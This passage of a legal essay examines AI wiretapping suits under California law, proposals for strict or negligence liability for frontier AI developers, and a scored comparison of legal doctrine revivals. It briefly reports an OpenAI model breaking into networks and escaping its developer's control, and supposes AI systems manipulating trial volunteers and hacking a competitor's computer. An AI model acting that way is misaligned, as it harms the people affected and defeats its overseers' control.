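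Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The trial judge in *Javier* adopted this test in 2023, after the appeal. He reasoned that a separate clause of the Act already prohibits use, and that clause would add nothing if the ban on listening also required use. He also noted that nobody in *Ribas* had asked what the listener meant to do with what she heard.

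The tests give different answers only for a vendor that could use a conversation but doesn't. The capability test fits the law's wording better, and it suits customers, who can't see a vendor's contracts or check what it does with their words. But a cloud software company can usually read what it processes. If that ability is enough, the test treats a vendor that promises never to use the data the same as one that sells it, so vendors have little reason to make the promise.

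Plaintiffs still have to describe the capability in some detail. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a case about chats between patients and the health care company Kaiser, the judge rejected a complaint that did not show how Salesforce could use the chats for anything except serving Kaiser. He accepted a second version alleging that Salesforce trained its AI models on the chats.

### Phone agents and note-takers

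In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs had called customer service lines that used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. The software can talk to callers itself or help human agents during a call, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). The first complaint, over a call to Verizon, failed in 2024. Judge Rita Lin held that Google was exempt from the Act because it was acting as a telephone company's agent, according to *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*.

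On February 10, 2025, the judge allowed an amended complaint to proceed. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its AI on the calls, but the judge found this insufficient under the capability test. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that she also found that Google learned what callers said at least as early as its business customer did, and so while the words were still in transit. She treated smartphones as telephones, which brought the case within the Act's original subject.

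Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. An AI assistant made by ConverseNow answered, "Thank you for calling Domino's," and took her name, address and credit card number. The assistant handles orders at more than a thousand stores in 43 states. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted the capability test and let both the wiretapping and recording claims proceed. ConverseNow's own marketing counted against it, because the company had advertised that processing millions of conversations a month made its "self-learning system" better every day.

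ConverseNow also argued that there was "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied that Taylor was concerned about her card details and address, which a caller could reasonably expect to be confidential.

ConverseNow's better argument was that it could not eavesdrop on a call it was answering, since Taylor spoke only to its software. Illston rejected this because Taylor believed she was talking to Domino's and nobody told her otherwise. That reasonably describes how Taylor was misled, but it fits the older cases awkwardly. In *Ribas*, a third person listened to two others talking, whereas on Taylor's call the alleged eavesdropper took the order. If the assistant was speaking for Domino's, then Domino's was the party to the call and ConverseNow was its tool. The claim works only if ConverseNow counts as a second, hidden listener because it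 kept the call and learned from it.

AI note-takers fit *Ribas* more closely, since the software listens to a conversation between other people. Otter.ai sells a service that joins and transcribes online meetings. People who had not agreed to this sued, alleging that Otter also used their words to train its models. Otter answered that it worked for the meeting's host and so was not a third party. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main wiretapping claims to proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own business, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and found that several plaintiffs had not shown they could reasonably expect privacy, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai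 Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Granola, another note-taking company, has faced a similar suit since July. Its software captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. That makes it harder for Granola to argue that everyone could see the note-taker and kept talking.

These rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. They also help plaintiffs less against a chatbot that people visit directly. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reported that courts were considering similar claims against ChatGPT and Grok. Someone who types into ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site is writing to OpenAI, and under *Rogers* a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it. The plaintiff would have to show that somebody else received the conversation.

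### "A total mess"

The plaintiff in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* had a strong privacy complaint. She had been diagnosed with anorexia and in June 2022 visited the website of a company that treats eating disorders. The site promised that communications were "100% confidential". It also carried the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' activity to Meta, and Doe began seeing advertisements for treatment on Facebook the same day.

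In October 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC*. He called the Act's language "a total mess" that gets bigger as technology changes. He accepted that the addresses of the pages Doe had viewed were the contents of a communication, since they revealed that she might have anorexia. But section 631 applies only to someone who reads or tries to learn the contents of a message while it is in transit. The Pixel sent its report about 0.2 seconds after Doe's click went to the website, and Meta had to reassemble the encrypted data before it could use it, so her message had already arrived by then.

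Chhabria admitted that it was strange for the result to depend on a fraction of a second, and said he was not very confident in his conclusion. His main reason was that judges in California read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, even in civil suits. He also worried that a broader reading of section 631 would make section 632 redundant online.

His reading is less helpful to the makers of AI phone agents. An agent has to interpret a caller's words to answer them, so it learns the contents during the call. The maker of a chat tool that merely stores transcripts for later analysis has a much better defense. The Act may therefore apply more easily to AI that converses than to the tracking software behind most of the lawsuits.

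Other judges have also complained about the text. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company Converse in a case about its website, and Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately that section 631 does not cover the internet. He pointed out that the legislature had updated other parts of the Act for cordless phones, cell phones and websites, so it knew how to update this one. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), a judge let a pen register claim proceed while acknowledging that this might disrupt the basic workings of the internet. Both judges thought any change was up to the legislature, but only the *Shah* judge would let people sue companies in the meantime.

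### Senate Bill 690

Senator Anna Caballero introduced Senate Bill 690 in February 2025 to address the problem. The original version would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the rules on wiretapping, recording and pen registers. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0, but it stalled in the Assembly, where privacy groups argued that it would let companies record people secretly for almost any commercial reason. Meta, Google, Amazon and X backed the bill, and Ortiz reports that opponents accused them of using small businesses' complaints to escape large privacy suits against themselves.

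The final version, which GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces, is much narrower and lets only the state attorney general bring a pen register claim against a private company over a website or app. The change also applies to pending claims filed within two years before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Assembly passed it 66 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. According to the bill's sponsor, the attorney general has never enforced the Act against online activity, so in practice these claims may stop.

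SB 690 does not affect the suits against Google, ConverseNow and Otter, because they rely on sections 631 and 632. Newsom urged the legislature to limit other website-tracking claims too, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*. Goodwin, in *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026), thinks companies should not expect more help soon, given how long this bill took. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that plaintiffs' firms are meanwhile moving to section 631 and the federal wiretap statute.

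### Privacy or settlements

The Act's defenders say that no newer law does the same job. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 covers online data directly, but it lets companies sell people's data unless they opt out, which they can do only if they know about the sale. It exempts most small companies. A website can say it shares data for "marketing" without naming the companies that receive it, and people cannot sue a company that breaks these rules.

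Courts have applied the older Act to some serious conduct. The period-tracking app Flo promised to keep users' health information private, then passed it to Meta through Meta's software. In 2025 a jury found that Meta had violated section 632.

Critics answer that such cases are rare among thousands of routine ones. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in a pending Ninth Circuit appeal, calls the $5,000 a "bounty" for people who visit websites in order to sue. The sponsor of Senate Bill 690 cites an analysis of 64 health care class actions in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million a case and payments to class members averaged $17.67 each. Low payments are common in large class actions, and the fees can still deter companies, but $17.67 is poor compensation for having a medical condition exposed.

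Federal courts require some real harm. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff whose website visit had been recorded could not sue in federal court, because the recording had captured nothing embarrassing or private. Judge Chhabria distinguished shopping for a football jersey from shopping for eating disorder treatment. The harm requirement does not apply in California state courts, so a plaintiff with a trivial complaint can still sue there.

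The defense is convincing for sections 631 and 632 and weak for pen registers, and the legislature drew the line in the same place. But the fixed payment rewards lawyers for finding many violations rather than serious ones. Meta learned about Doe's possible anorexia despite a promise of confidentiality, and Doe lost in court, while plaintiffs who had only loaded a plumber's home page could expect a settlement. Requiring proof of loss would not solve this, because the harm from a leaked diagnosis often appears much later and is hard to trace. A smaller fixed sum for routine data and a larger one for health or financial information would work better.

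Complying with the law is easy for businesses that use AI phone agents and note-takers. A shop can announce at the start of a call that an outside company's AI is answering and recording it, and a caller who objects can hang up. Getting consent is harder for a website that loads a dozen trackers before its first page appears.

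## Strict liability for dangerous activities, from reservoirs to AI

A person who sues over a dangerous activity does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but does have to prove a loss, unlike someone who sues under California's wiretapping law. This form of strict liability grew out of a lawsuit over a burst reservoir in Victorian England. Several legal scholars now want courts to apply it to companies that build advanced AI.

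### The reservoir and the coal mine

In 1860 John Rylands, who owned a cotton mill in Lancashire, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir for it. While digging, the contractors found old mine shafts filled with loose soil and did not seal them. When they filled the reservoir that December, water burst through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working, causing £937 in damage.

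Rylands had not been careless himself, and the law did not hold him responsible for his contractors' mistakes, so Fletcher lost in the first court. On appeal, Justice Blackburn reasoned from older rules, such as the one that made a farmer pay when his cattle strayed. He held that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

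Courts in Massachusetts and Minnesota soon accepted the rule. New York's highest court rejected it in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), after a paper mill's steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbor's property. The court said, "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," and reasoned that people who benefit from industry should accept some of its accidents. New Hampshire and New Jersey also rejected the rule in the 1870s. In 1936 the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply it to an oil company's ponds of salt water, partly because storing water is a natural use of land in a dry state.

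More states accepted strict liability after 1889, when a dam owned by a private fishing club in Pennsylvania failed and the flood killed more than 2,200 people in and around Johnstown. The survivors won nothing from the club in court. Most American states now accept some version of the rule, although they usually apply it to dangerous activities instead of things that escape from land.

### The six factors and the shorter test

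The American Law Institute turned the rule into a test. Section 520 of its Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors that help a judge decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

1. whether it creates a high risk of some harm to people, land or movable property;
2. whether the harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
4. whether the activity is uncommon;
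5. whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens;
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A plaintiff does not need all six factors, but one alone is rarely enough. Henson (2024) explains in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that most courts first ask whether reasonable care can remove the danger, because if it can, negligence law is adequate.

Judge Richard Posner took that approach in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad sued the shipper for the cleanup cost of about $981,000. Posner declined to impose strict liability because he saw no reason to doubt that careful maintenance and inspection would have prevented the leak. He added that the law treats activities, not substances, as abnormally dangerous.

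The Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. It must also not be in common use, so a dangerous activity that becomes common no longer qualifies.

### From balloons to airliners

In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), New York's Supreme Court held a balloonist liable for damage done by a crowd as well as by his balloon. Charles Guille had gone up over New York City and come down in Swan's vegetable garden, hanging out of the basket and calling for help. More than two hundred people rushed in, breaking fences and trampling plants. The balloon did about $15 of damage, but a jury awarded Swan $90 to cover the crowd's damage too. The court upheld the award because a balloonist cannot steer and should expect such a landing to draw a crowd. The judges treated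 the landing as a trespass. Henson cites the case as a ruling that ballooning is abnormally dangerous, but that category did not exist yet.

When airplanes arrived, lawmakers at first preferred strict liability. The Uniform Aeronautics Act, a model state law of 1922, made an aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, and about twenty states adopted it. A New York court reached a similar result without a statute in 1933, after a plane hit a power company's tower. In 1938 the first Restatement listed flying among its "ultrahazardous" activities. The reasoning was that people on the ground had no part in the flight and could do nothing to protect themselves.

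The rule lasted about a generation. The drafters withdrew the model law in 1943, and many states repealed their versions as flying became safer and more familiar. In 1977 the Restatement (Second) still imposed strict liability for ground damage in a separate section, but most courts declined to follow it. Washington's highest court explained why in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), after a plane came down on a garage in Seattle. The court held that flying had become too common to count as abnormally dangerous and that reasonable care could control its risks, so the garage's owner would have to prove negligence.

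Negligence law also became easier to use against airlines. Planes seldom crash when everyone has been careful, so many courts let a jury infer carelessness from the crash. Under this principle, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a victim goes uncompensated only if the airline persuades the jury that it was careful. Losing strict liability could therefore make little practical difference to a family on the ground.

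### Blasting and nuclear power

Strict liability for blasting has lasted much longer. New York's judges imposed it in 1849, after workers digging a canal blew rock into a neighbor's house. For many years they still required proof of negligence if the blast only shook a building, but they dropped that requirement in *Spano v. Perini* (1969). Contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage. The court reasoned that the blaster, rather than the neighbor, should bear the cost of the damage.

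Blasting is old and very useful, so age and usefulness do not explain why the law treats it differently from flying. It has remained a job for a few specialists, and even a careful blast can crack a nearby wall. A contractor can insure against such damage and include the premium in its bid, so the city that wants the tunnel pays for it.

Nuclear power fits the six factors better than almost anything else, but Congress did not leave liability for it to judges. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their total liability, originally at $560 million. Later amendments required every operator to contribute to a second pool of money if an accident exhausts that insurance. They also required operators to give up most defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so that victims would have to prove only causation and damage. Regulators decided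 that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify, although insurers still paid claims.

### Henson and the hospital software

Renee Henson, then a visiting law professor at the University of Missouri, argues that some uses of AI already meet the six-factor test. Her example is software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the software passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose. The software chose patients by predicting how much their care would cost, and hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients.

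The example is a poor fit for strict liability. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to change what the software predicted, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. This suggests the main problem was a design mistake that better testing could have found, and negligence law covers such mistakes. Henson answers that fixing one bias may create others nobody has noticed. She also estimates that the remaining bias could harm almost four million Black patients, but she gets this number by treating the remaining 16 percent of the bias as 16 percent of Black patients.

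Henson recognizes that the test needs changes. She would drop the questions about common use and location, since AI is widely used and has no particular location, and give more weight to whether the makers can predict what their system will do. She would also copy Price-Anderson by requiring two layers of insurance and limiting AI companies' liability. A judge following her proposal would have to rewrite the test before applying it, and only a legislature could create the insurance system.

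### Weil and the near miss

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, to using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He thinks courts judge negligence too narrowly. If a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so big. By the same reasoning, a developer that had done all the usual testing would probably escape liability for releasing a model it did not understand.

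Strict liability would still not cover the worst outcomes. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them all, so additional deaths would cost it nothing. Weil proposes punitive damages, extra money a court can award to punish and deter a defendant. If a model causes a limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk as well as the harm. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer serious side effects.

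In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil gave an example of the risk a jury might have to price. Suppose a released model had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the company would owe $81 billion for risks that never materialized. If releasing the model was expected to produce ten near misses, the damages in each case would be $8.1 billion.

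Weil accepts that the plan works only if near misses are much more frequent than catastrophes. He told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, awards of that size would total $10 trillion, enough to account for a million deaths. Awards for ten near misses would account for only 10,000 deaths, and a company would have little reason to worry about anything worse. A model that behaves well until it can do serious damage might produce no near misses.

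The law also limits punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, and a developer that followed every accepted precaution has probably shown neither. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. If a participant in the imaginary drug trial lost $5 million, that would limit punitive damages to about $45 million instead of billions. In 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A better precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court allowed $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But Weil wants to count potential harm to the whole world, not just to the victim.

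He rejects Henson's model of capped liability. He thinks a cap makes sense if the goal is to make sure victims receive something, but it gives a company no reason to consider losses above the cap. He also thinks regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how to do the same for a very capable AI model.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School answered both scholars in 2026 with *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that negligence law can cover most of the harms they worry about, and that strict liability would discourage too many useful activities.

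His main objection is that a developer would pay for all of the harm its model causes while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose that each year a free health chatbot earns its developer $5 million and prevents $100 million worth of illness among its users, but also causes $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability the developer loses $15 million a year and shuts the chatbot down, although the public is much better off with it. Under negligence the developer can keep it running because it isn't liable for that harm.

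Weil answers that customers should pay higher prices and that the government should subsidize AI that benefits the public. Higher prices may work for software sold to hospitals, but not for a free chatbot or a model that anyone can download. Ramakrishnan adds that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular answer, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse risky questions. A problem with Ramakrishnan's argument is that blasting a subway tunnel also benefits millions of people who never pay the contractor, and courts still make the contractor pay for cracked walls.

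Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. In his view, releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless, just as Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI said when Adam Raine's family sued it. A company that defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not make the model safe would risk punitive damages.

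Ramakrishnan and Weil agree that bankruptcy weakens the incentive to be careful, but they draw different conclusions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability either disaster would ruin the company, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might find that it had been careful and let it survive. This works only if executives expect juries to notice the difference between the releases. Weil's plan has a similar weakness, because it requires juries to estimate the chance of extinction.

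Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to help victims prove negligence. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that clearly violates what people expect of a safe product, the case would go to a jury without further evidence of negligence. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would qualify. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Plaintiffs may need this help because many independent experts on AI safety used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

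This approach is close to aviation law, where juries could infer negligence from a crash. Unlike the strict liability that applies to blasting, it would leave some victims without compensation when the developer had been careful. But judges would have to change the law much less, because they already draw the same inference for plane crashes and defective products.

Ramakrishnan does not think tort law is enough on its own. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent might have no claim against the developer unless judges widened its duty of care. Strict liability for dangerous activities is similarly limited to injuries to people and property. Any kind of liability also gives developers a reason not to look too closely for dangers, since their own research could become evidence against them. He therefore wants regulators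 to check models before a disaster happens.

### Applying the six factors to a frontier model

**Risk of harm.** A court would need evidence of risk to people or physical property. An OpenAI model broke into several networks in July, which shows that a model can escape its developer's control. But under *Hamidi*, an intrusion that damages nothing does not count as harm to a computer. Models that can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen pose a clearer physical risk.

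**Severity** is the plaintiff's best factor. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the danger of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Their lawyers would struggle to argue that the possible harm is small, though they could still argue that it is unlikely.

The reasonable-care factor supports Weil, because developers have no reliable method for making a very capable model safe. Ramakrishnan would say that a careful developer can decline to release a model. But if that counted as reasonable care, blasting would fail the test too, because a contractor can always decline to use dynamite. The factor makes sense only if it measures the danger that remains when the activity is done carefully. Many complaints about chatbots do not meet this standard. Florida, for example, accuses OpenAI of cutting safety tests to one week, which is an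 allegation of carelessness, not of a danger that care cannot remove.

Weil argues that training a frontier model is clearly not in common use, because only a few companies can afford it. The history of aviation weakens his argument. Few people have ever operated an airliner, yet courts came to see flying as common because planes were part of everyday life. More than a billion people now use AI, so courts might see it the same way. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the argument further.

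The location factor suits reservoirs and dynamite, because they endanger few people in an empty valley. It suits AI less well, because a model on a server can reach computers in any country. A court might ask whether the developer tested the model on an isolated machine or one connected to the internet, but that question is about how careful the developer was.

**Value to the community.** AI models write software, help diagnose illness and prove theorems, so a judge would probably not find that the dangers of AI as a whole outweigh its benefits. A plaintiff would have a better chance arguing that the dangers of one particular ability outweigh its benefits. Few people need a model that can design a new pathogen, for example. But a model that finds security flaws helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them, and Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could draw a sensible line between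 such abilities.

Strict liability for a released model faces another obstacle. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable on this theory because the danger comes from using the goods. Gun makers have won cases on this basis. The objection does not apply to a model that a developer is still training or testing on its own computers, because nobody has bought it and no user has misused it. A dangerous model that escapes during testing and injures someone would therefore make the strongest case for strict liability, and the closest parallel to the reservoir in Rylands.

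Weil says that applying existing law mechanically to AI would probably not lead to strict liability. He calls strict liability "a substantial doctrinal innovation" that courts should adopt if the evidence of catastrophic risk persuades them.

### Courts and state bills

Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that "clearly applies" to AI developers under existing law. None of Florida's ten counts against OpenAI is for an abnormally dangerous activity. Early suits over chatbots and suicide have mostly concerned negligence and defective products. Lawyers have little reason to add a harder claim when they already have evidence of rushed testing.

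Legislators in at least two states have proposed strict liability by statute. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), introduced on February 27, would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. A developer would not be liable if the user intended the conduct or caused it through carelessness, but could not argue in its defense that a machine has no state of mind. The sponsors had introduced an earlier version, *H 5224* (2025).

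New York's version would cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only injuries to people who were not using them, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The bill went to an Assembly committee in January 2026. A Vermont bill described in BillTrack50's *VT H0792* (2026) would instead hold developers liable for failing to use reasonable care.

The Rhode Island bill is less strict than it sounds. It would make a developer's liability depend on the AI system's conduct rather than on the developer's own care, much as the law holds an employer responsible for an employee's mistakes. If a shop asked an AI agent to collect competitors' prices and the agent broke into a competitor's computer and destroyed its records, the developer would have to pay, however thoroughly it had tested the agent. But if an AI system missed a tumor that a careful doctor would also have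 missed, the patient would recover nothing.

That approach could also hurt some victims. The bill's defenses apply to existing common-law claims as well as the new one, so a patient who could prove that the developer had skipped its safety tests might still lose if the system had performed as well as a competent doctor. Gilrein (2026), testifying against the bill for the trade group TechNet, argued that strict liability should apply to inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology, and that the bill would make Rhode Island "a national outlier".

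## What the cases have in common and how well revivals worked

Strict liability for dangerous work is the only one of the six revivals that most American courts now accept. Plaintiffs who relied on the other five won awards, injunctions or settlements until higher courts or legislatures limited those doctrines.

### The six revivals compared

| Doctrine | First purpose | New target | Gap that prompted its use | Years from first success to first major limit | What it won | What replaced it |
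|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deodand | Forfeiting an object that caused a death | Railways | Families could not sue over a death | About 2 (1833 to about 1835) | Awards of up to £2,000, few of them paid | Fatal Accidents Act 1846 |
| Trespass to chattels | Protecting movable goods | Telephone hacking, spam, scraping | No statute on telephone hacking and no federal law on spam | 7 (1996 to 2003) | Injunctions against spammers and scrapers | CAN-SPAM Act for email, nothing for scraping |
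| Common carriage | Making carriers and inns serve everyone | Social media, search engines | No rule against platforms excluding or demoting people | 2 (2022 to 2024) | Preliminary rulings that did not last | Nothing so far |
| Public nuisance | Clearing blocked roads and foul trades | Lead paint, opioids, e-cigarettes, social media | Public costs that individual lawsuits did not recover | 6 (2002 to 2008) | Over $50 billion in opioid settlements; a $567 million order that Meta plans to appeal | A ban on product claims in Ohio, nothing in most states |
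| Wiretapping law | Stopping telephone taps | Website chat tools and trackers, AI phone agents | Weak rights for individuals under newer privacy law | 3 (2022 to 2025) | Many settlements and a jury verdict against Meta | Enforcement by the attorney general for pen register claims, nothing for the rest |
| Strict liability | Making farmers pay for straying cattle | Reservoirs, blasting, flying | Accidents that happen without carelessness | 5 (1868 to 1873) | Compensation for damage from blasting and similar work | Negligence for flying, an act of Congress for nuclear power, nothing for blasting |

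The dates depend on what counts as a success. The two-year figure for the deodand relies on Lord Campbell's recollection in 1845 that judges had been quashing awards for a decade. The six-year figure for nuisance runs from the ruling that let Cincinnati sue gun makers to Rhode Island's lead paint decision. Counting from the Rhode Island jury's 2006 verdict would reduce it to two years. New York's rejection of the reservoir rule in 1873 bound only New York courts.

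The next table scores each revival from 0 to 2 on the five tests. A 2 for side effects means the revival caused few.

| Doctrine | Courts accepted it | Reached the harm | Changed conduct or paid victims | Side effects | Lasted or led to a statute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Trespass to chattels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Public nuisance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
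| Deodand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Wiretapping law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Common carriage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On acceptance, strict liability scores 2 because most states apply some version of it. Trespass scores 1 because *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* limited the claim to harm to the owner's property. Nuisance scores 1 because courts in California and Rhode Island reached opposite results on nearly the same lead paint. The wiretapping law also scores 1 because most rulings applying it to AI come from trial judges at an early stage. The deodand scores 0 because the Queen's Bench threw out almost every large award. Common carriage scores 0 because the Supreme Court set aside the one federal appeals ruling in its favor.

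Strict liability covers the harm it is meant for, because blasting cracks walls even when done carefully. Trespass covers an overloaded server but not wasted working time. Nuisance suits can fund the removal of lead from houses, but courts disagree on whether many private injuries add up to a public one. The wiretapping law applies to a hidden listener, but it sets the same $5,000 whether the conversation was about a pizza order or a diagnosis. The deodand punished deaths that nobody could sue over, but the jury based the amount on the value of the train rather than the life. Ohio's common carrier claim scores 0 because a duty to treat everyone equally doesn't determine which page a search engine should put first.

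Nuisance and strict liability score highest on money, nuisance because of the opioid settlements and strict liability because a blaster's neighbor can collect without proving the blaster was careless. Trespass claims stopped Bidder's Edge and some bulk mailers but did not stop spam. Companies often settle wiretapping claims, but the people they recorded can receive very little. The Crown collected little from deodands, and no money is known to have reached the families of the Sonning victims. Google never had to change its search results.

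Strict liability had few side effects because judges limited it to a small number of trades. Common carriage scores 2 only because it rarely took effect. A deodand could take property from a blameless owner, though juries could set a token sum. EFF warned that trespass claims had dangerous implications well beyond spam, and the *Oyster* ruling confirmed this until *Hamidi* rejected its reasoning. Nuisance scores 0 because companies paid billions before most states' highest courts had decided whether the claim was valid. The wiretapping law scores 0 because lawyers used it against plumbers with ordinary websites.

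The deodand does best on the last test, because Parliament gave families a claim eight days after abolishing it. Trespass still applies to scrapers, though Congress wrote separate rules for email. Ohio's legislature ended nuisance claims over products, while other states kept them. California barred private plaintiffs from bringing pen register suits but left the rest of its wiretapping law alone. Negligence replaced strict liability for flying. Common carriage has produced neither a regulator nor a lasting ruling against a platform.

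Changing any single score by one point could reorder the middle four, but it would not move the top or the bottom.

### Patterns, and the cases that break them

The first plaintiffs to win often have sympathetic facts. Thrifty-Tel's attackers had kept paying customers off their telephones, and Rylands's reservoir had flooded a working mine. In *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (2012), the law professor Kyle Graham argues that the first cases about an innovation may be unlike the later ones, yet the rules they produce persist. *Thrifty-Tel* is a close fit, because the harm was so plain that the court could concentrate on whether electronic signals count as physical contact, and its answer survived *Hamidi*. *Trespass Torts and Self-Help for an Electronic Age* (Sharkey, 2008) describes how the tort spread to spam, robots, hacking and spyware within a dozen years of *Thrifty-Tel*.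 Ohio's suit against Google is an exception, because the state won its first ruling without identifying anyone who had been hurt.

A higher court often restores a harm requirement later. *Hamidi* did this for trespass, and *Popa* did it for wiretapping claims in federal court. Rhode Island's insistence on a public right limited nuisance in a similar way. New York instead made blasting claims easier in 1969, when it stopped requiring that flying rock hit the building. Remedies probably explain the difference. Blasting plaintiffs sue over cracked walls, so they have always lost something. Intel wanted only a court order, and wiretapping plaintiffs can collect a fixed sum, so people can bring either kind of claim without having lost anything. Lastowka's *Decoding Cyberproperty* describes several legal commentators who, like Epstein, proposed dropping the harm requirement for computers.

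Defendants can settle claims based on a weak legal theory even after a court rejects it, but only while courts might still accept it. A federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim against the cigarette companies in 1997, and the companies still settled with the states. Johnson & Johnson escaped Oklahoma's $465 million judgment in the same year that it joined a settlement of up to $26 billion. Railway companies, by contrast, had no reason to bargain over deodands because the Queen's Bench would almost certainly quash the awards.

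Legislatures usually step in eventually. Parliament acted 13 years after the first railway deodand, Congress acted on spam seven years after *Thrifty-Tel*, and California acted on pen register claims four years after *Javier*. Parliament replaced the old rule with a better one, Congress supplied a weaker one for spam, and Ohio and California cancelled claims. Common carriage is an exception because legislatures moved first. Florida and Texas passed their platform laws in 2021, before any court had accepted the theory, and judges then limited the statutes. Scraping is another exception because judges still decide those cases under the harm rule from *Hamidi*.

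Governments seem to do better than private plaintiffs, but the evidence is mixed. They won the largest sums, all through nuisance claims and the claims brought with them. Rhode Island and Oklahoma, however, lost in their own highest courts, and Ohio's theory has the lowest score. The strict liability rule, which has the highest score, came from suits by private mine owners and householders. Suing for a whole population adds to the pressure to settle, but it doesn't make the legal theory sounder.

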